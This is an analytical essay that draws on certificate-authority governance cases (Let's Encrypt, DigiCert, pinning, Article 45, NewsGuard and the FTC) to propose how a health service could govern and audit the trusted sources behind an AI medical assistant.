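On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered a bug in its check of CAA records, in which site owners name the authorities that may issue certificates for their domains. When a certificate covered several domains, the software sometimes checked one domain several times instead of checking each once. The bug affected about three million certificates, or 2.6 per cent of its certificates in use. Within days, site owners had replaced more than 1.7 million, and Let's Encrypt revoked these. It also revoked 445 certificates for domains whose records forbade it to issue them. It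 did not revoke more than a million others by the revocation deadline, arguing that breaking so many sites would do more harm than the bug. Its certificates last only 90 days, so the rest would expire by the summer.

Some DigiCert customers proved control of a domain by putting a random value in its DNS records. The value was supposed to begin with an underscore so that it could not double as an ordinary subdomain, but DigiCert had omitted the underscore in some cases since 2019. Although only domains that let strangers create subdomains were at real risk, in July 2024 the rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

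Alegeus Technologies, which runs payment systems for health benefits, obtained a temporary federal court order in Utah that stopped DigiCert from revoking its certificates. Operators of other critical services said they could not replace their certificates in time either. DigiCert gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August, about four more days.

Let's Encrypt's decision not to revoke a million certificates shows why it helps to sort cases by evidence of harm, and why short lifetimes make leniency safer. The court order shows why a health service's agreements with publishers should state in advance that it may suspend a source without notice, for any reason related to patients' safety.

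### Keys and roots that nobody could replace in time

An anchor can also be so rigid that people lose access because it does not accept a sound replacement. Key pinning had this fault. Chrome's built-in pins for Google's sites had exposed the DigiNotar attack, and a later standard let any site send browsers a list of keys to accept for it in future. In 2015 an intermediate beneath the Chinese authority CNNIC issued certificates for Google's domains, and Internet News' *Google Stares Down Yet Another Fraudulent SSL/TLS Certificate* (2015) explained that browsers with Google's pins would not accept them.

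A browser kept a site's key pins for as long as the site had asked, sometimes a year, and the site could not reach visitors to correct a mistake. In 2016 Smashing Magazine, a web design publication, changed its certificate and locked out returning readers, whose browsers still expected the old keys. A site that pinned only its authority's keys would also lock out returning visitors if browsers removed that authority. An intruder who briefly controlled a site could pin their own keys and hold the site to ransom. Few sites adopted pinning. Chrome dropped it in January 2019 and Firefox a year later.

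The health service records which key each source uses to sign its documents, which is a form of pinning. If the regulator loses its key, the assistant will reject genuine leaflets until somebody updates the record. The service should therefore record a second key, which the regulator keeps offline, and staff should be able to change the record within an hour.

A root certificate's expiry date is known years ahead, but one expiry still caused widespread failures. When Let's Encrypt began, few devices had its root, so it relied on a cross-signature from an older root, DST Root CA X3, which expired on 30 September 2021. By then, newer devices had received Let's Encrypt's own root, but phones with old versions of Android had not, because their makers no longer sent updates.

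To keep those phones working, Let's Encrypt got a new cross-signature from the owner of DST Root CA X3 that outlasted the root itself. This worked because old Android versions ignored a root's expiry date. But some other old software, including a widely used version of OpenSSL, followed the chain to the expired root and rejected it, even if it also had the newer root. The fix for the phones therefore broke connections from older servers and computers. When the extended cross-signature was about to expire in 2024, Cloudflare avoided the problem by moving its customers to a different authority as their certificates came up for renewal.

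### Measuring and limiting dependence

Google had to estimate Chrome's reliance on Symantec during an investigation, using another browser's data. The health service can do better by measuring its reliance on each source before anything goes wrong. Measuring also helps because a search tool can come to favour a few sites without anyone intending it, as happened with user-written pages.

The easiest way to measure dependence on a source is to count citations. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 daily answers cite the regulator. This overstates the dependence, much as the 42 per cent did for Symantec, because other listed sources could supply many of those answers. To see how many, the service can replay a day's questions on a test copy of the assistant with the regulator blocked. Suppose 4,500 of the 6,000 still get a sound answer. The regulator is then irreplaceable for the other 1,500, or 15 per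 cent of all questions.

The service should limit the share of questions for which a source is irreplaceable. Limiting citations instead would push the assistant towards worse sources on questions that the regulator answers best. The right limit depends on how many questions the service could handle without the source. If it can call on ten pharmacists, and each answers 90 questions a day at five minutes a question, they can take 900 a day. No source should then be irreplaceable for more than 9 per cent of questions. The regulator is irreplaceable for 1,500, so the service needs substitutes for at least 600 of them.

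Staff have to review a substitute and set its scope in advance, because a full review takes two days, which is too long in an emergency. Doses need more reserve sources, since the assistant requires two sources to agree on them. If there are only two, losing either one stops all answers about doses. If there are three, the assistant can continue after losing one, but on the earlier figures the share of dose questions that two sources can settle falls from 89.6 to 64 per cent.

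A setting added in Chrome 128 lets site owners rehearse a removal by making the browser behave as if the cut-off date had already passed, so they can see which sites would fail. The health service's replay serves the same purpose. Each replay can use a random 500 of the 10,000 questions, which would estimate a 15 per cent share to within about three percentage points. The service should repeat the replay every few months and have staff practise the telephone calls as well.

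If a source has become careless but has not been compromised, the health service can adapt the method that Chrome used on Entrust. It would accept no new pages from the source and keep those a pharmacist has already approved until their review falls due. It should judge whether a page is new by the date its own log first recorded it, not the date on the page. The method needs one change because, unlike a certificate, an old leaflet may become wrong when its source issues a new one. If the source changes a page, the assistant should use neither version until a pharmacist has looked at both.

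### A week without the regulator's site

Suppose first that a flooded data centre takes the regulator's site down for a week. The outage doesn't make anything the service already holds false. If the assistant fetches every page live, about 42,000 questions that week will have to be answered by substitute sources or pharmacists, or go unanswered. If the service keeps verified copies of the regulator's 2,000 leaflets, the assistant can keep answering from them.

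If the regulator keeps revising its usual 20 leaflets a week during the outage, ten of the copies, or 0.5 per cent, will be out of date on average. That would affect about 210 of the 42,000 answers. Staff can reduce the number by taking urgent alerts from the regulator by email or telephone. They also have to watch the regulator's seven-day listing, which will lapse at the end of the week unless somebody telephones the regulator and extends it by hand.

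Now suppose the site is up, but an intruder controls it. The stored copies that worked as a fallback in the outage can now do harm, because some may contain the intruder's text. The assistant should immediately stop using everything from the regulator, including the copies, until somebody knows when the break-in began. Substitute sources can answer 4,500 of the 6,000 questions a day. Ten pharmacists can take 900 more, and the assistant has to send the patients who ask the remaining 600 to their own pharmacists.

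Suppose the regulator establishes after two days that the intruder got in 30 days earlier. The service can restore every copy whose hash it logged before that date. At 20 revisions a week, about 86 leaflets changed during the 30 days, so only about 65 questions a day would still lack an answer. Up to 3,900 past answers drew on a leaflet after it had changed, but staff can check the 86 leaflets first and trace only the answers that drew on false ones. They should also ask the regulator for a list of every alert it issued in that time, because an intruder who suppressed a warning would have left the old page unchanged, and comparing hashes would not reveal this.

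| | Outage | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Live pages | Unavailable | Do not fetch them, even though they load |
| Stored copies | Keep using them | Suspend them all, then restore those logged before the break-in |
| Urgent alerts | Accept them by email or telephone | Accept them only after calling a known contact |
| Past answers | No action | Trace those that used a false page |
| When the site recovers | Resume after the usual automatic checks | Review it like a new source, and replace its recorded keys |

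In the first hours nobody may know whether the cause is a flood or a break-in, because a regulator that discovers an intruder may take its own site offline. Until the regulator confirms the cause, the assistant should use only copies more than a month old. On the figures above, this withholds about 86 leaflets and leaves about 65 questions a day unanswered, which is a small loss if the cause turns out to be a break-in.

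## Deciding who controls the list

Suspending the regulator from the list would send hundreds of patients a day to pharmacists, and whoever orders it may be wrong. The health service has to decide who holds that power and who can overrule them. Browser makers have held a similar power over certificate authorities for decades. Certificate authorities and governments have both challenged it, so there is a record of each arrangement's strengths and weaknesses.

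### How browser makers govern certificate authorities

Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a root programme, which sets conditions for certificate authorities, reviews applicants and removes those that fail. Educated Guesswork points out that an authority in practice needs all four to accept it, because few site owners will pay for a certificate that fails for some of their visitors. Any one of the four can therefore end an authority's web business.

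The four companies and the authorities agree on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum. Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues note in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (2025) that the forum's members lead governance of web certificates although they operate outside any specific regulatory framework. A ballot passes if two-thirds of the votes from authorities and more than half of those from browser makers support it.

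The browser makers have more power than this rule suggests. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime to 398 days. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would refuse new certificates that lasted longer, and the other browser makers followed. When the Forum voted in 2025 on cutting the limit to 47 days, no authority voted against it. Those that disliked the idea knew that the browser makers could impose it anyway.

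Root programmes also require each authority to hire and pay an outside auditor, normally every year, to check the authority's practices against published criteria. Auditors have missed serious problems. DigiNotar had an auditor's approval, and eMudhra's guessable keys were public for long enough to span at least one yearly audit. CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, had narrowed what its auditors looked at.

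An audit mostly tests whether staff followed their procedures, so it is poorly suited to finding a fault in software that staff use correctly, or an intruder who has altered the records the auditor reads.

Public incident reports reveal some of the problems that audits miss. When an authority breaks a rule, it has to explain the failure on a public tracker such as Mozilla's Bugzilla, where anyone can question the account. Over several years, these reports can reveal a pattern that a single audit would not. Google's case against Entrust, for example, rested on six years of compliance failures. The health service could similarly ask its 40 sources to publish a note whenever they correct a dose or a warning, and treat a source that never reports a mistake with some suspicion.

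### One authority, several lists

Fina, the Croatian authority that issued the false certificates for 1.1.1.1, was on the European Union's list of approved providers and in Microsoft's root store, but the other three root programmes did not accept it. Its false certificates would therefore have worked in much Windows software but not in Chrome or Firefox, or on a phone.

Suppose four browser makers judge certificate authorities independently, and each wrongly accepts a careless one 10 per cent of the time. About 34 per cent of careless authorities would get onto at least one list (1 − 0.9⁴), but only one in 10,000 would get onto all four. Having several lists limits the damage, since most people use a browser that rejects the authority. It doesn't protect people whose software uses the laxest list, and an attacker can look up which list that is.

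Sound authorities can also lose out. If each of the four browser makers wrongly rejects a good authority 5 per cent of the time, about 19 per cent of good ones will be rejected at least once, and one rejection is enough to drive customers away. The companies' judgements are also not independent, because they read the same audits and incident reports, so all four will sometimes overlook the same fault.

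A health service that borrows another country's list of medical sites must decide how to combine it with its own. Accepting sources on either list lets in the mistakes of both, while accepting only sources on both lists excludes good ones that one country has not yet reviewed. Requiring both is the better rule for information about doses, but accepting either probably does little harm for advice about daily life with arthritis.

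### Article 45

In the EU, each member state appoints a supervisory body that publishes a list of the providers that may issue "qualified" certificates. Accredited assessors examine each provider at least every 24 months. Fina issued its false certificates over 18 months, so it could have issued all of them between two assessments. A qualified website authentication certificate, or QWAC, names the person or organisation behind a site.

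EU law created QWACs in 2014, but few sites outside financial services adopted them. By 2020 all the major browsers had removed the special display for extended validation certificates, which also name a site's owner. In June 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise QWACs and show the owner's identity.

The Commission wanted people in every member state to be able to find out who runs a website, and it wanted the providers that check this to be legally liable for their checks. It also had a political aim, digital sovereignty. All four root programmes belong to American organisations, and European voters and courts have little say in whether the programmes accept a European authority.

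The security researchers who opposed the plan worried more about the list of approved providers than about the identity label. If a browser had to accept every provider that a government approved, a government could get one of them to sign a false certificate for any site and read its visitors' traffic. The Record reported that more than 300 experts signed an open letter asking the EU to make clear that Article 45 would not interfere with decisions about keys and certificates. The number of signatories later passed 500. A separate industry letter called the proposal "a dangerous intervention". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that the plan revived an outdated approach, since identity certificates had already failed to help users.

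The researchers' fear had a precedent in the unauthorised Google certificates from the French agency ANSSI, after which Chrome limited the agency's certificates to French domains. The negotiators' text of November 2023, reproduced in inza.blog's *Final text of article 45 in #EIDAS2 Regulation* (2023), stated that QWACs could face no mandatory requirements beyond those in the law. Critics thought this would forbid restrictions like Chrome's. Supporters called the critics' campaign disinformation and said that qualified providers already met the same security standards. Dikshit and colleagues found that several prominent arguments were about drafts, and about readings of those drafts that differ from the law as adopted.

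The final law took effect in May 2024. *Article 45 Requirements for qualified certificates for website authentication* (Better Regulation, 2024) requires browser makers to recognise QWACs and display the identity data. As an exception, *Article 45a Cybersecurity precautionary measures* (Better Regulation, 2024) allows a browser maker to act against an identified certificate, or set of certificates, if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must then notify the Commission and the national supervisory body. If that body investigates and leaves the certificate's status intact, it asks the browser maker to end its measures.

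This exception would cover eMudhra's guessable keys. It fits the Entrust case much less well, because Google's complaint was not about any identified certificate. The supervisory body that judges the browser maker's concern also belongs to the system that approved the provider.

How much this matters depends on what "recognise" means in practice, and so far the interpretation has favoured the browser makers. The law's preamble leaves them free to secure connections as they think best. A European technical standard from 2025 set out two designs. In one, the QWAC also secures the connection, but only if its issuer is in the browser's own root store as well as on a government's list. In the other, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and the site supplies a separate QWAC identifying the site's owner. Either way, a government's approval alone does not let a provider vouch for connections.

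Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, contains code for fetching a separate QWAC. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) announced QWAC support starting with Firefox 153, and keeler's *enable QWACs by default on desktop* recorded that the change did not affect Firefox for Android. The Commission's detailed rules, reproduced in *eIDAS*, apply from 6 January 2027. If the Commission or a court later interpreted the duty to recognise more broadly, the researchers' objection would apply again in full.

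The label may mislead people. Dikshit and colleagues found that one permitted kind of QWAC may involve weaker identity checks than an ordinary organisation certificate, and they knew of no official guidance on how browsers should show the difference.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no official list of approved news sites, but a federal agency has investigated NewsGuard, a company that keeps a private one. Two media executives founded NewsGuard in 2018. Its journalists score sites out of 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. The company rates more than 35,000 sources and publishes each site's response beside its rating.

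Since May 2026, NewsGuard's paid browser extension has displayed these scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard (2026) gave the example of TASS, the Russian state news agency, which it scores at 15. The extension labels a source after the chatbot has answered and does not change which sources the chatbot uses.

NewsGuard also sells its ratings to advertisers that want to keep their ads off disreputable sites. This business interested the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law. On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered the company's methods, ratings, customers and correspondence since 2018.

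The FTC was investigating whether advertising agencies had agreed to withhold business from certain publishers by using shared lists of sites that were not "brand safe". Competitors can break antitrust law by jointly refusing to deal with someone. In the FTC's account, common standards also spared the agencies from competing to offer better ones. If the largest agencies all follow one list, a publisher with a low rating can lose much of its income, and an advertiser who disagrees with the list has few other agencies to turn to.

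NewsGuard replied that the FTC was punishing it for its opinions. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) relied heavily on statements by Andrew Ferguson, who wrote shortly before becoming the FTC's chairman that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. The company denied this bias, noting that Fox News scored higher than MSNBC. It had already produced more than 40,000 pages of documents, and said its legal costs had exceeded 28 per cent of its revenue from the service under investigation.

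The FTC denied the petition in March 2026. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson argued that the agency had not singled out NewsGuard, because 17 demands were outstanding, including some to advertising agencies and trade associations. He also argued that his earlier statements described an enforcement priority, and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published in the nine months since the demand. Ferguson was ruling on a complaint about his own remarks, although the FTC can enforce such a demand only through a federal court.

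NewsGuard had already sued, on 6 February. It had an encouraging precedent in a federal judge's order blocking a similar demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. The D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025) left that order in force while the FTC appealed.

In September 2025 the FTC allowed Omnicom to merge with Interpublic on terms that, NewsGuard says, effectively stop the merged company from using its ratings. NewsGuard also says the FTC widened the terms after Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low score, complained that the draft did not cover NewsGuard. Dentsu, WPP and Publicis settled on similar terms on 15 April 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. Havas followed, and the FTC announced that all the "Big Six" agencies were now under such orders.

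The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) binds WPP's American business for ten years. It bars the company from directing advertising by political viewpoint, by judgements about whether news reports are true, or by a third party's journalistic standards. The company may use a list based on these criteria if an advertiser expressly asks for it, but may not offer that advertiser's list to other clients.

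The day after those settlements, the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlements had resolved the matter. It told the court that this outcome proved it had not been retaliating. Gordon Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, told The Washington Times (2026) that the company had no contracts with the three agencies, which in his view undercut the claim that the case was about competition.

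A judge then refused to issue an injunction against the FTC because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The judge left NewsGuard free to ask again, and NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that in October 2026 the appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm it had suffered. Because of the settlements, no trial has tested whether the agencies colluded, and the refusal of an injunction did not decide whether the FTC retaliated.

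The FTC's competition argument concerns what buyers do with a shared list, so it could be sound even if every NewsGuard score is fair. NewsGuard's free speech argument could also hold even if the agencies did collude, because a smaller rater might raise a powerful publisher's score to avoid a year of legal fees.

The orders do not cover AI companies, but a regulator could make a similar argument against several AI providers that jointly adopted one rater's list. Letting each customer choose its own list is closer to what the WPP order permits.

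### Who should judge an AI system's sources

The best argument for leaving the decision to the AI provider is speed. Mozilla blocked eMudhra's certificates within three hours of the warning, and a provider that blocks a planted site protects every customer at once, including those with no reviewers of their own. But a provider's mistakes spread just as fast, and a publisher has little recourse if the provider can remove it at will, as Google can remove certificate authorities from its root store.

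The institution that deploys an assistant knows what the assistant is for and answers to the people the assistant harms. A health service can list a charity as a trusted source on travelling with injections and on nothing else, which no general-purpose provider would bother to do. The institution's decisions also affect only its own users. But it needs expert staff, and a health service may be tempted to leave out a charity that criticises its waiting times.

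Independent raters can spread the cost of reviewing over many customers and publish the criteria they use. NewsGuard's founding principle was that neither governments nor secret algorithms should decide what news people read. But raters mostly judge whole sites by journalistic standards, and a site that corrects its errors promptly and names its owners can still publish the wrong drug dose. A rater that everyone uses also becomes a single point of failure.

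A state regulator already decides what a medicine's leaflet may say, under laws that elected representatives passed and courts can review. No private company can claim that kind of authority. But government control is most dangerous where the government has an interest in the answer. NewsGuard (2026), in its complaint against the FTC, quoted a Supreme Court ruling that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". People can also turn to another source if a private list is bad, but they may not have that option if the law requires the list.

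If users choose their own trusted sources, there is no central list for anyone to capture, and the people choosing are the ones who bear the consequences of a bad answer. But few people understood even the browser padlock, and a patient who could reliably vet medical sites would have little need for the assistant. Users can safely narrow the list or see why a source is on it, but letting them add sources for questions about drug doses would defeat the list's purpose.

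Whoever decides what goes on it, an approved list concentrates editorial power in its keeper, as Einarsson and colleagues warned after their study in Iceland. A common reply is that search engines also select sources, and less openly. The open-web version of the Icelandic assistant never cited the country's public broadcaster, though nobody had decided to exclude it. Abolishing the list would therefore not abolish the power to select. But a list is stricter than a search ranking, because it rules out unlisted sites for every question, while a low-ranked site can still turn up for some.

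It is better to make the list only as strict as the evidence allows. A pharmacist can show that a dose is wrong, and nearly every other pharmacist will agree, but nobody can show in the same way that an opinion on EU membership is wrong. A closed list is therefore easy to defend for drug doses but hard to defend for politics, where it would be better to include outlets with different views and tell readers who owns them.

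### Conflicts of interest

AI companies pay some publishers for their text. OpenAI, for example, has licensing agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp. A licence can improve answers because the model gets whole articles instead of extracts, but it also gives the company a commercial reason to prefer that publisher's pages.

A customer can test whether an assistant's use of sources has changed. Suppose the health service puts the same 500 questions to the assistant before and after its provider signs a deal, and the partner's share of the answers rises from 10 to 16 per cent. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 100 times. The rise could still come from better text or some other change to the model rather than favouritism, so pharmacists should compare the two sets of answers without seeing the sources.

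Many of the other parties have interests too. Authorities pay their own auditors. Google runs a browser, a certificate authority and some of the logs used to check authorities. NewsGuard benefits when people distrust chatbots, because its extension is worth more to them. The health service will want its own hospitals on the list, and its most important source, the medicines regulator, is part of the state. Nobody can remove all these interests, but the public log can record them, and reviewers can stay out of decisions about sources in which they have a stake.

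### A division of roles

No single party comes out well on every count, so the health service should split the work.

| Task | Who does it | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a source or widen its scope | Two reviewers at the health service, one of them a pharmacist | Decide on a source in which they have an interest |
| Enforce the list | The provider's search filter and the service's own software | Add a source |
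| Suspend a source in an emergency | The duty pharmacist, or the provider if there is a security threat | Hear the appeal |
| Monitor the log | A pharmacists' association and the sources themselves | Change the list |
| Hear appeals | An outside pharmacist, a patient and a lawyer, none of whom works for the service, the provider or the regulator | Put a source back for doses before a pharmacist has checked its pages |

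Excluded publishers should be able to appeal, and so should patients who think an important source is missing. The panel might have 14 days to decide. A suspension should stay in force during the appeal, because wrongly keeping a dangerous page does more harm than wrongly suspending a safe one. If 50 answers a day draw on a hospital's page, wrongly suspending it for 14 days affects 700 answers, many of which another source can supply, whereas wrongly keeping a dangerous page for that long gives 700 patients bad advice. If the service makes 300 listing decisions a year and publishers contest 5 per cent of them, the panel hears 15 appeals a year, a manageable load for volunteers.

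In the Fina case, Cloudflare missed logged certificates for its own address, which shows that monitors can fail. A pharmacists' association would probably do better because it would have far fewer entries to read, and planting an occasional test entry would show whether it does.

The eMudhra case tests the emergency power, and the division works well there because the pharmacist can act first and explain afterwards. Article 45a also lets browser makers act first, but the health service sends appeals to people who had no part in admitting the source. For an authority like Entrust, which was careless but not compromised, the two reviewers can decline to renew a listing without having to prove a breach.

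Suppose a ministry orders the health service to list a government website. The service could adopt the two-certificate design, which would let the assistant tell patients who runs the site without accepting the site as a source on doses. If the law required the service to accept it on doses too, the division of roles could not prevent that. It could only ensure that the log recorded the order, its date and the ministry's reasons.

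The NewsGuard case is a harder test of this division. A low score from a rater could prompt a review but could not remove a publisher, and the publisher could appeal, which answers much of the FTC's concern about shared lists. The division does little about NewsGuard's own complaint, because a government agency could still send the pharmacists' association a 31-part demand for documents, and the association might stop monitoring to avoid the cost. The service should therefore appoint at least two monitors, preferably one abroad, and agree in advance to pay their legal costs.

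Symantec's slow removal suggests that an appeals panel cannot fix dependence on a large source. The duty pharmacist will hesitate to suspend the regulator as a source, even if the rules allow it, unless the service already has substitutes ready.
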